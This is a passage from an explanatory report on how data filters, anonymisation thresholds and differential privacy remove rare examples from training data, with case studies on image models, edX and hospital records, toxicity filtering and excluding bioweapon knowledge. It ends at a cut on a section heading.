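After weighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data, instead of 14% less, and "man" was 1% more frequent, instead of 6% less. (OpenAI's post gives the two words in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) The changes also shrank for most of the other words OpenAI checked. OpenAI then trained the filtered model further using the weights, and it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples of bias found earlier. The weights were meant only to undo the filter's effect, not to correct bias the unfiltered model already had, such as favouring male chief executives.

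Weighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed entirely. The weight grows without limit as a(x) approaches zero, but at zero there is no image left to weight. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of women, and the filter removes 140 of them, including all 20 that show breastfeeding. A weight of 1.15 on the other 860 brings their total back to about 990. The frequency of "woman" then looks almost normal, but the model has still seen no picture of breastfeeding. If one or two had survived, a developer could give them very large weights, but this resembles repeating them many times, and repeated images were the ones OpenAI's earlier models copied.

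### Looser filters in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion

For its next image generator, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The card reports that these changes enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

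The card gives no figures for that improvement, but it reports that DALL·E 3 tended by default to draw people who looked White, female and young. The filter change can't fully explain this, because OpenAI had changed much else about the model. A model can also draw more women and still represent them badly. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, especially pictures of women.

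OpenAI relied more on checks after training, including a classifier that screens finished pictures for "racy" content. On one test set, the first version of this classifier wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless images. The improved version wrongly flagged 10% and caught about 88% of the racy ones, nearly as many as before. A false alarm blocks one picture, and the developer can adjust the classifier later without retraining the generator. OpenAI still blocks some rare uses on purpose. It lists nudity in a medical context, for example, among the early model's harmful outputs.

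In late 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company had removed adult content from the training data using a detector made by LAION, the group that compiled the dataset. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to prevent the model from making either images of children or pornographic images, because a model that could make both would probably lead to disaster.

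Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks. In its announcement, *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 did well on buildings, landscapes and wildlife, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company therefore made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further on data from a less aggressive filter that wrongly removed fewer images, and it reported better anatomy and hands.

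Stability AI's announcement is weak evidence that version 2.1 improved, and that version also had more data and more training. The company published no count of the lost images and no breakdown by gender, but it had little reason to invent a fault in its own filter. The episode also supports OpenAI's view that later training can teach a model what a filter removed, at least when the developer still has the images. The repair was incomplete, since the model card for version 2.1 still warns that faces and people may not be generated properly.

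### Filters that check whether a caption fits

Most image filters check for something other than sex or violence. Many captions on the web are useless because they consist of product codes, search keywords or words like "blank", so developers often use CLIP to remove image-caption pairs that don't match. CLIP turns the image and its caption into embeddings, and the filter keeps the pair if the similarity between the embeddings exceeds a threshold. This method was used for LAION's datasets and for DataComp, a benchmark for choosing image-text training data.

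Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the DataComp version to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%. They ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images and found about 11,000 that showed a single face. The software labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards, because the filter kept male faces at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher. Male faces were more likely to pass only above the age of about 20, while among younger people female faces were more likely to pass.

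By contrast, captions containing "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. This is probably because these captions are usually in English and usually describe the picture, and the filter favours both. Two studies of whether the filter disadvantages women could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used only faces and the other used only the word "woman". Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed much less often than those with other identity terms, although the filter was not set up to detect offensive content.

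The results for race don't fit a simple pattern either. Hong and colleagues grouped the faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had reported their own race. Faces in the Asian group passed least often, followed by the White and Latino groups, and those in the Black group passed most often. The geographical pattern was more consistent. English captions passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other language, and most of the lowest rates were for websites with non-Western country domains.

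DataComp's developers had already removed what their software classed as sexual, but the software missed some sexual content. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit captions among about 4,100 image-caption pairs from websites that an outside service had categorised as unsuitable for work. Eleven of those 211 pairs also passed the CLIP filter.

All the demographic labels in this audit are guesses made with software or word searches. The researchers also acknowledge that some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions, in which case a fair filter would remove more of them. Because they trained no models, the audit can't show how the removals affect a trained model.

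Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) supply part of that evidence in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. Vision-language models learn to relate pictures to text. They trained one on five billion English image-text pairs selected by CLIP and another on an equally large random sample of English pairs. The table gives both models' error rates.

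| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP-filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests with mostly Western pictures, average | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| Household objects across incomes and countries | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Everyday objects from six world regions | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Landmarks around the world | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| Guessing where a household photo was taken | 72.5% | 82.8% |
| Guessing the country of an everyday object | 68.9% | 78.2% |
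| Guessing the region of an everyday object | 55.8% | 63.7% |

The team reports that the average error on cultural diversity (the last six rows) was 49.5% without the filter and 55.0% with it. Most of that gap comes from guessing where a picture was taken. The filter raised the error by only one or two points on recognising what a picture shows, which matters more in most uses. A second filter, which the team trained on web data in many languages, gave an average error of 61.8%, so broader training data doesn't by itself make a filter fairer.

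The CLIP-filtered model showed less gender bias on one measure. When it matched randomly chosen photographs to "male" or "female", its results were 14 points away from an even split, compared with 31 for the model trained on random pairs. This doesn't contradict the audit, which used different data, but it is a reason not to infer a model's bias from a count of faces.

### Keeping only English captions

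Many developers also discard every image whose caption isn't in English. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect by training models on English image-caption pairs, on pairs in all languages, and on pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models of each kind, and each model processed ten billion pairs. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, made a similar comparison with larger models at Meta.

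| Training data | Accuracy on world landmarks | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues: English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Pouget and colleagues: all languages | 46.2% | 66.8% |
| Pouget and colleagues: all languages, translated | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Chuang and colleagues: English only, 13 billion pairs | 52.8% | 80.4% |
| Chuang and colleagues: all languages, 13 billion pairs | 65.8% | 79.5% |
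| Chuang and colleagues: all languages, 29 billion pairs | 69.0% | 81.3% |

The English filter gives good results on ImageNet, the test that developers quote most, but poor results on landmarks. One of the English-only models mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. If a developer used a model with that weakness as a caption filter, it might well reject a correctly labelled photograph of the Milad Tower, and the next model would have even less chance to learn to distinguish the two towers.

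The filter also widened the gap in accuracy between pictures from poorer and richer homes. On photographs of household objects, the English-only model was right 29.9% of the time for the lowest income group and 62.4% for the highest. Training on translated captions from all languages narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so most of it has other causes.

Pouget and colleagues recommend training on all languages first and finishing with English. A model that spent the last sixth of its training on English pairs scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, keeping roughly a third of the gain from global data. A model that switched from English to translated global data for the last third of training reached 49.2% on landmarks, almost the same as one trained on global data throughout. This result doesn't support the researchers' conclusion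 that models trained on English first never quite catch up on cultural tests.

Chuang and colleagues avoided the compromise only by increasing the number of training pairs 2.3 times, so that the model saw as many English pairs as before. Even with the extra pairs, a smaller model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.5% to 78.8%.

Meta's method of selecting image-caption pairs is unusual because it is designed to protect rare subjects. The team compiled lists of concepts from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and counted how many captions mention each one. If a concept's count c is below a cut-off t, they keep every pair that mentions it. For a more common concept, they keep each pair with probability t/c. At the cut-off of 170,000 that Meta used for its earlier English dataset, they would keep about a tenth of the pairs for a concept with 1.7 million captions, and all the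 pairs for one with 500. They set a different cut-off for each language so that rare concepts supply about 6% of matches in each. When they tried a single cut-off for every language, common concepts crowded out rare ones in the languages with fewer captions, and accuracy fell.

This method can protect a rare subject only if the caption names it and the name is on the list. If a photograph of an unusual skin condition had the caption "photo", the program would count it as an example of a very common concept and probably discard it.

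Not all newer models have followed Meta. Chuang and colleagues note that SigLIP 2, a Google model from 2025, used data that was 90% English. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes selecting captions in a target language as a typical step, along with removing poor-quality pairs, duplicates and potentially malicious content.

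## Anonymity thresholds: rare diagnoses and unusual students

Anonymisation removes unusual records on purpose, because they are the easiest to trace to a person, whereas the filters described so far remove them as a side effect. Hospitals and universities anonymise records before releasing them, so a model trained on the released data can learn only from what is left.

### How k-anonymity works

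Removing names does not make people anonymous. Cohen (2022) notes in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* that census block, age and sex alone were enough to single out 44% of the people in the 2010 US census. Traits like these are called quasi-identifiers. Each may be harmless on its own, but an outsider who knows several can pick out one person's record.

k-anonymity is the requirement that every record share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. El Emam, Paton and colleagues (2011), in *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, describe the usual way to achieve it. The custodian first generalises the data, replacing exact values with broader ones, and then suppresses whatever is still too rare by deleting or masking it. The table shows the result for five invented patients when k is 2.

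| Patient | Original age, district and diagnosis | Released age, district and diagnosis | HIV test (released unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34, North, asthma | 30–39, North, asthma | Negative |
| 2 | 37, North, asthma | 30–39, North, asthma | Positive |
| 3 | 61, South, pneumonia | 60–69, South, pneumonia | Positive |
| 4 | 66, South, pneumonia | 60–69, South, pneumonia | Positive |
| 5 | 52, South, porphyria | Masked | Negative |

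Grouping ages by decade gives each of the first four patients a match. Patient 5 has no match because nobody else has porphyria, a rare metabolic disorder. The custodian therefore masks all three of patient 5's traits. Much broader categories would have kept patient 5 in the table but made the other four records less useful.

When suppression is the only method used, all records with a given combination of traits are kept if at least k records share it, and all are removed if fewer do. Retention therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as on how rare the combination is. If ten hospitals each have four patients with the same traits and apply k = 5 separately, all 40 records disappear, whereas pooling the data first would keep them all. Even a common diagnosis can disappear if other traits divide its patients too finely. For example, 60 patients spread evenly over 20 combinations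 of age and district make only three records per combination, which is below the threshold of five.

Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee privacy. Both patients in their sixties tested positive for HIV, so a neighbour who knows that one of them was in hospital with pneumonia learns that patient's test result without knowing which record is whose. Cohen also describes how readers can sometimes infer hidden details if a custodian generalises only as far as necessary. Patients 1 and 2, for example, cannot both be 34, or the table would have given their exact age. Cohen proves that in some datasets such reasoning recovers much of the hidden data.

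### Harvard and MIT's most active students

In May 2014, a team from Harvard and MIT released student records from the first year of their online courses on the platform edX. The original file held 841,687 registrations in 16 courses. To comply with US law on student privacy, the team chose k = 5. It treated country, gender, age, level of education and course as quasi-identifiers. It also included the number of messages each student posted in the course forum, because outsiders could count them.

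The team compared two methods. One relied more on generalisation, grouping birth years in pairs and higher forum post counts in fives, and it removed 18% of the registrations. The other relied more on suppression and removed 24%. Students who had earned a certificate made up 5.1% of registrations in the original file, 2.9% after the first method and 2.8% after the second.

Although their share fell by only about two percentage points, filtering removed most of the certificate earners. By the formula in the first section, a group's retention rate is the overall retention rate multiplied by the group's share after filtering and divided by its share before. For the first method, this gives 0.82 × 2.9/5.13, or about 46%. The same calculation for the other students shows that the removal rate rose steadily with the amount of a course they had completed.

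| Student's involvement in the course | Original registrations | Removed by the first method | Removed by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered only | 292,852 | 12% | 18% |
| Opened fewer than half the chapters | 469,702 | 17% | 24% |
| Opened half or more, no certificate | 35,937 | 31% | 38% |
| Earned a certificate | 43,196 | 54% | 59% |
| All | 841,687 | 18% | 24% |

These rates are accurate only to within a point or two, because the published shares are rounded. The forum counts are probably the main reason for the pattern. Only 8% of students had posted anything, so a student with 23 posts was likely to be unique. Students who posted were also usually more active in other ways. Course size also mattered. The smallest course lost 44% or 54% of its registrations, depending on the method, while the largest lost 4% or 6%, partly because the team had no forum data for it.

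Among students who had opened at least half the chapters or earned a certificate, the median number of recorded actions fell from 3,645 to 2,194 with the first method (a 40% drop) and to 2,052 with the second (a 44% drop). The share of women fell from 29% to 26%, while the share of students with a bachelor's degree stayed at 63%. The correlation between grades and days of activity fell only from 0.80 to about 0.75, but the correlation between forum posts and total activity fell from 0.29 to 0.12 or 0.19, depending on the method. A researcher who checked only education or grades could easily have concluded that anonymisation had done little harm.

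In the released data, the share of registrations that led to a certificate is little more than half the true figure. A model trained on this data to predict who will finish a course would have fewer than half the successes to learn from, and many of the busiest students would be missing. The team did not train such a model, so the effect on predictions is unknown. It did publish these comparisons, so later users could find out what was missing.

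Even after these deletions, some of the remaining students were identifiable. Cohen selected 135 students whose certificates, alone or with one of gender, birth year or location, made them unique, and searched for matching profiles on LinkedIn. He found three, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%, though his ethics board did not allow him to contact them to confirm the matches. All three had also failed to complete a course, which an employer could have learned in the same way. Three out of 135 is a low rate for students chosen because they were easy to identify, but the search required only a one-month subscription costing about $120. Experts had prepared the edX data with legal advice, which makes it harder for defenders of k-anonymity to dismiss this attack as they had earlier ones, by saying that the data had not been properly anonymised.

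The protection failed because the team had applied k = 5 to the traits recorded for each course and, separately, to the list of courses a student took, but not to all of these together. When Cohen combined them, 15.3% of the students in the released data had fewer than four others like them. To fix this by suppression alone, the team would have had to delete the records of another 73,136 students.

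### Rare diagnoses in Mannheim

Kamdje Wabo, Sokolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss*, studied 719,387 stays at University Hospital Mannheim in Germany from 2010 to 2024. They anonymised the data with ARX, a widely used program, using only two quasi-identifiers, the main diagnosis code and the length of stay.

ARX grouped records into clusters and replaced each length of stay with its cluster's average, a method called microaggregation. When too few records still shared a combination of diagnosis and length of stay, it masked both values. The researchers then fitted the same statistical model to each version of the data to estimate length of stay from the diagnosis, the patient and the year of admission.

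| | Original | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with masked values | 0 | 5,564 (0.77%) | 12,315 (1.71%) | 18,858 (2.62%) |
| Distinct diagnosis codes | 7,715 | 4,814 | 3,803 | 3,256 |
| Broader diagnosis categories | 1,404 | 1,170 | 1,059 | 979 |
| Standard deviation of length of stay | 9.7 days | 3.3 days | 3.3 days | 3.3 days |
| Model's prediction error (root mean square) | 8.57 days | 1.58 days | 1.55 days | 1.54 days |

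At k = 5, masking fewer than one stay in 100 removed 38% of the diagnosis codes. The 2,901 codes that disappeared accounted for at most 5,564 stays, or fewer than two each on average. At k = 15, 58% of the codes disappeared. This loss is not visible in the overall retention rate, which was above 97%, or in ARX's own measure of information loss, which stayed below 10% at every setting.

Some diagnoses stayed in the data but lost many of their records. For example, a rare infection lost 78% of its records at k = 15, and several musculoskeletal conditions lost up to 43%. Masked stays also averaged 7.2 days at k = 5, compared with 6.5 for the rest.

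The apparent improvement in prediction comes from the averaging. ARX used the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long stays than an ordinary average does. For example, a cluster with stays of 2, 4 and 27 days has a geometric mean of 6 (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 27), so all three patients appear to have stayed six days. A model that predicts six days for each of them is exactly right on the anonymised data but still wrong by 4, 2 and 21 days on the original data.

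For the same reason, the share of variation that the model attributed to diagnosis rose from 29% to 83%. The mean stay also fell by 1.8 days. (The paper's detailed results show an unchanged median of four days, although its abstract reports a shift of one day.)

Because ARX applied masking and averaging together, Kamdje Wabo and colleagues say that they can separate the two effects only indirectly. The division is still fairly clear from their figures. Before averaging, the stays that ARX left unmasked at k = 5 had a standard deviation of 9.65 days, compared with 9.74 for all stays, so masking alone hardly changed the spread. Nearly all of the drop to 3.3 days must come from averaging. The lost codes must be due to masking, because averaging changed only the lengths of stay. The trend across the three settings fits this explanation, since more codes disappeared as k rose while the spread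 of stays barely changed.

Averaging the lengths of stay probably also kept the masking low, because exact lengths would have divided the records into smaller groups, and more of those would have fallen below the threshold.

Kamdje Wabo and colleagues designed a worst case, in which ARX altered the outcome that the model had to predict. A study of some other outcome might suffer much less. They also didn't let ARX group related codes, so it treated E11.40 and E11.41, two codes for type 2 diabetes, as different diagnoses. Merging such codes into E11 would have kept some rare ones from being masked, but with less detail. ARX masked values without deleting any rows, so a later user can count how many stays lack a diagnosis but cannot tell which diagnoses were masked. The test was mild in another respect, because a real release would usually include age, sex and other traits, and would need more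 suppression.

For the diagnoses that remained, the anonymised data gave nearly the same ranking of which conditions keep patients in hospital longest as the original data, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. Most estimated effects were also close to the originals. About 7% of diagnosis categories switched from longer stays than average to shorter ones, or the reverse, but nearly all of these had been close to average. The comparison leaves out the categories that disappeared, which numbered 234 at k = 5.

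Kamdje Wabo and colleagues warn that hospitals and health services could overlook patients with rare conditions if they plan from such data. Their paper does not study actual planning decisions. They propose a reporting checklist, ADAQI, to make such losses visible.

### How more traits increase the loss

El Emam and colleagues included more quasi-identifiers in two prototype files of Canadian hospital stays that they prepared for public release. Both files included age group, sex, diagnosis and treatment. One added region and the other length of stay. The researchers limited the chance of correctly identifying a patient to 0.05, which corresponds to k = 20.

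In each Canadian file, the researchers had to mask the diagnosis in nearly 20% of records, compared with 2.6% in Mannheim at k = 15. The Canadian threshold was somewhat stricter, but the data also covered a whole country and grouped similar diagnoses, both of which should have reduced the loss. The additional traits are therefore probably the main reason for the difference.

Small groups of records lost the largest share of their diagnoses. The masking removed the diagnosis from 17% of records in western Canada and 53% in the northern territories, which supplied only 0.3% of the records. It affected 11% of stays of up to a week, 44% of stays of eight to 14 days, and every stay of 64 to 84 days, so the public file would be useless for finding out why some patients spend ten weeks in hospital.

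The custodian has some control over these losses. The share of masked diagnoses rose from 20% to 30% when El Emam and colleagues gave the exact number of days for stays of up to a week instead of grouping those stays into one category. It fell to 10% with a threshold equivalent to k = 5, which they consider suitable for trusted recipients who sign a data-sharing agreement. They recommend this kind of file for complex research.

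### Fixed limits in health law and usage studies

US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, let a hospital remove a fixed list of identifiers instead of counting similar records. The current text, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lists 18 kinds. Most are obvious, such as names and telephone numbers, but two have numerical thresholds. The hospital must remove ages over 89 or combine them into a single category of 90 or older. It may keep the first three digits of a patient's postal code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and must otherwise replace them with 000.

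These limits apply whatever the dataset contains. A file with 5,000 patients in their nineties would meet almost any k-anonymity threshold, but the hospital would still have to combine their ages. A model trained on that file could not learn how treatment should differ between a patient of 91 and one of 99. Diagnoses are not on the list, so the record of a 45-year-old with an extremely rare disease might stay in the data, unless the hospital knew that the record could identify the patient or considered the disease a uniquely identifying characteristic.

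The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) acknowledges in its guidance that the remaining risk is very small but not zero, and that the lost information may make the data less useful. Hospitals can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identification in a particular dataset is very small. They can also share a "limited data set", which may include exact ages, dates and postal codes, for research and certain other purposes. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

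AI companies apply minimum counts when they study how people use their products. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, groups conversations with the chatbot Claude by topic and leaves out groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. This keeps one person's unusual request out of the published results, but it also hides rare uses. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a study of a million conversations would omit any use that accounted for fewer than one in 20,000. The omission affects a report, not a training set, but it could influence a later model if developers used the report to decide what to test or what data to collect.

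### Why custodians accept the loss

El Emam and colleagues list several cases in which people identified patients in released health data. In a Canadian case, a broadcaster matched a database of adverse drug reactions with obituaries and identified a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a drug. In another case, an expert witness identified most of the patients in a registry of neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer. Deaths at 26 and childhood cancers are uncommon, so such a record could describe few people. Masking protects the patients who are easiest to identify, but their records are often hardest to replace.

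Sharing unmasked data under an agreement reduces the loss, but a model trained on that data may still reveal information about the patients. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) tested membership inference attacks, which use a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular person's record was in its training data. The smallest groups were generally the most vulnerable to these attacks. In medicine, membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training data had the same disease.

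### Differential privacy and its cost for small groups

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record, so a developer can keep unusual records in the training data. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure, often about one in a million.

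Strong differential privacy, by definition, restricts learning most for the rarest cases. Feldman argued that a model may have to learn a rare subpopulation from a single example, and differential privacy limits what it can learn that way. Suppose a model that never saw a certain record would label it correctly 10% of the time. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, training on that record can multiply this chance by at most e (about 2.7), to at most 27%. Each added record also can't divide the chance of an error by more than e. Under both limits, the maximum chance of a correct label rises to about 73% with two such records and 90% with three.

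Strong protection also lowers average accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With ε at about 1, the best private model reached only 60% accuracy, compared with over 99% without privacy. Exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8, which means a result can be about 3,000 times as likely with a person's record as without it.

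Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the loss of accuracy on a rare class using images of handwritten digits. They reduced the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. A model trained with differential privacy, with ε at 6.23, recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

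The loss comes from how DP-SGD, the usual training method, handles each example. It computes a gradient, which is the change to the model that would reduce the error on that example. It then shrinks any gradient above a fixed size (clipping), adds the gradients together and adds random noise. In this experiment, each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, compared with nearly 30 of each common digit. The model was still bad at 8s, so their gradients were large and clipping shrank them the most. The clipped gradients were then too weak to have much effect against the noise. Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, but together they reduced it to 77%.

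Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps on photographs of faces and on tweets in African American English, but those results are harder to interpret. The 500 darker-skinned faces came largely from a different collection than the 29,500 lighter-skinned ones, so the photographs may have differed in other ways. To make training on tweets practical, the researchers tagged about 90% of them with an emoji that revealed the answer. Rarity also doesn't always lead to a large loss of accuracy. On photographs of wildlife, the private model did well on reptiles despite having relatively few of them in its training data.

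Later studies suggest that the accuracy a group loses under differential privacy depends on more than the group's size. In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), differential privacy lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points for the well-represented classes and 68 for the underrepresented class. But on two datasets about people, the smaller group did not always lose more. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, traces unequal losses to three causes: differences in the features of the groups' data, clipping, and unequal group sizes. A small group whose data is easy to learn may therefore lose little accuracy.

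Developers may also be able to reduce the gap. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that the gap appears mainly when developers reuse training settings chosen for a model without privacy protection. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes changing the clipping method, because adjusting the limit automatically during training can disadvantage groups with large gradients. It is uncertain how much any of this would help patients with rare diseases. A review, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), found only a handful of medical studies that compared effects across groups. Those studies mostly compared groups by age, sex and race, and their results depended heavily on context.

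Modi and colleagues combine differential privacy with a filter that repeatedly removes outlying examples during training. In their main tests, known attacks could then barely detect whether a planted example had been in the training data, and average accuracy hardly changed. The filter also leaves the formal privacy guarantee intact. The researchers describe the additional harm to minority groups as mild when the groups are sufficiently large or the filter removes relatively few examples, but this offers little reassurance about a disease with only a handful of patients in the data.

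## Removing toxic and dangerous material, and what models then fail to recognise

While custodians anonymise records to protect the people in them, developers remove toxic and dangerous text to change how a model behaves. Several teams have therefore trained models with and without such text to measure what a model loses when it is removed.

### Less toxic output, worse recognition

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the data. For the toxicity experiments, the paper used C4 without its blocklist, scored each page with Perspective, and removed the pages that scored above one of five thresholds. Before testing a model on a task, the paper trained it further on examples of that task. Any consistent differences that remained should therefore come from pretraining.

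Models trained on the most heavily filtered data were the least likely to continue a prompt with toxic text, which is what developers usually want. But they were the worst at identifying toxic text in three collections of labelled examples, even after training on examples from the same collections. On each collection, the best model was one trained without the least toxic pages.

Filtering also affected scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the change in score relative to a model trained on all the pages. The last column covers school science as well as biomedical questions.

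| Pages removed | Data kept | All question answering | Science and biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −3.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −2.9% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −3.3% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −2.5% |
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% | +0.7% |

The team notes that the decline may simply be due to having less data. That is probably part of the explanation but seems not to be all of it, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data raised the average score (last row). The differences are small, though, and some may be chance.

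A second experiment, which removed one source at a time from the Pile, more clearly separates the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the data, barely changed toxicity identification (up 0.2%). Removing books, only 7% of the data, lowered it by 1.3%, and removing pages linked from Reddit, another 7%, lowered it by 1.5%. Books and web pages contained the most toxic text in the collection. Books also scored high for quality, as a well-edited novel may still contain plenty of swearing and sex.

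The losses in that experiment were modest. The largest average fall was 1.9%, after the team removed all the Common Crawl text, although the score on one set of deliberately difficult hate speech dropped from 88.7 to 85.3. The models are also small by current standards. Even so, the result is a concern for anyone who plans to filter a model's training data and then use it to moderate a forum.

### Why some toxic text can help

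In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, and raised 4chan's share of the data in steps from 0% to 25%. They trained two models at each step.

They had a theory about why this might help. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap of concept i as

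E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other concepts j

where v_i is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with one of them. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare kind of sequence overlapped heavily with the others, and the overlap fell sharply as the team added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may be tangled up with unrelated concepts, and a developer who suppresses one will damage the others.

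The larger models became better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan text rose, roughly in line with the theory. Simple classifiers that used the models' activations to detect toxicity were also about one percentage point more accurate on average with 25% 4chan text than with none.

The team then tried several ways of reducing toxic output, including a polite instruction in the prompt. They also tried preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores (from 0 to 100) on one set of prompts, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

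| Treatment | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Preference training | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic with any of the treatments. Steering it hard enough to reach the score of 2.6 did more damage to its general ability, so a fairer comparison is between weak steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other. The 4chan model was still less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and had lost much less general ability.

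The benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text, and above that share the steered models became more toxic again. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Their design also differs from undoing a filter, because they added text from a single forum to already clean data, while a toxicity filter removes far more varied pages from a web crawl. The models with 4chan text also trained on somewhat more data in total.

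### Keeping out dangerous knowledge

Deliberate exclusion has worked better when the target was factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They used a language model to extract a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter removed any document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

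In a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text, the strong filter removed 9.4% of documents. In a weaker version, a classifier checked the documents that the word list had flagged and approved nearly half of them, which reduced the share removed in this phase to 5.0%. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

They measured the missing knowledge with questions that experts consider related to the threat but harmless in themselves. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, close to the unfiltered model's score of about 50%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

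They found no overall loss outside biology. They describe the effects on general tests, which included school and college biology, as minor. They also warn that removing this much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't cover.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, with a wider target that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, using the same number of documents for each model. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

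That outcome depended on where they set the threshold. A filter that was too aggressive did most of its damage in chemistry and biology, so the team used those subjects to choose between filters. A filter's effect is also hard to predict. The classifier that best separated harmful from harmless documents in a preliminary test, on text written by a language model, was useless as a second check on real documents. Adding it slightly increased the model's score on dangerous subjects.

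Both studies are good evidence that a careful filter can preserve most ordinary science knowledge, at least the part that exams cover. They are weaker evidence about rare, harmless knowledge closely related to the material being removed. For example, a college chemistry exam is unlikely to show whether a model can still help someone who has inhaled a pesticide.

Developers already use such filters on the training data of released models. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says in its documentation for an openly downloadable model that it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

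### Filtering words instead of documents

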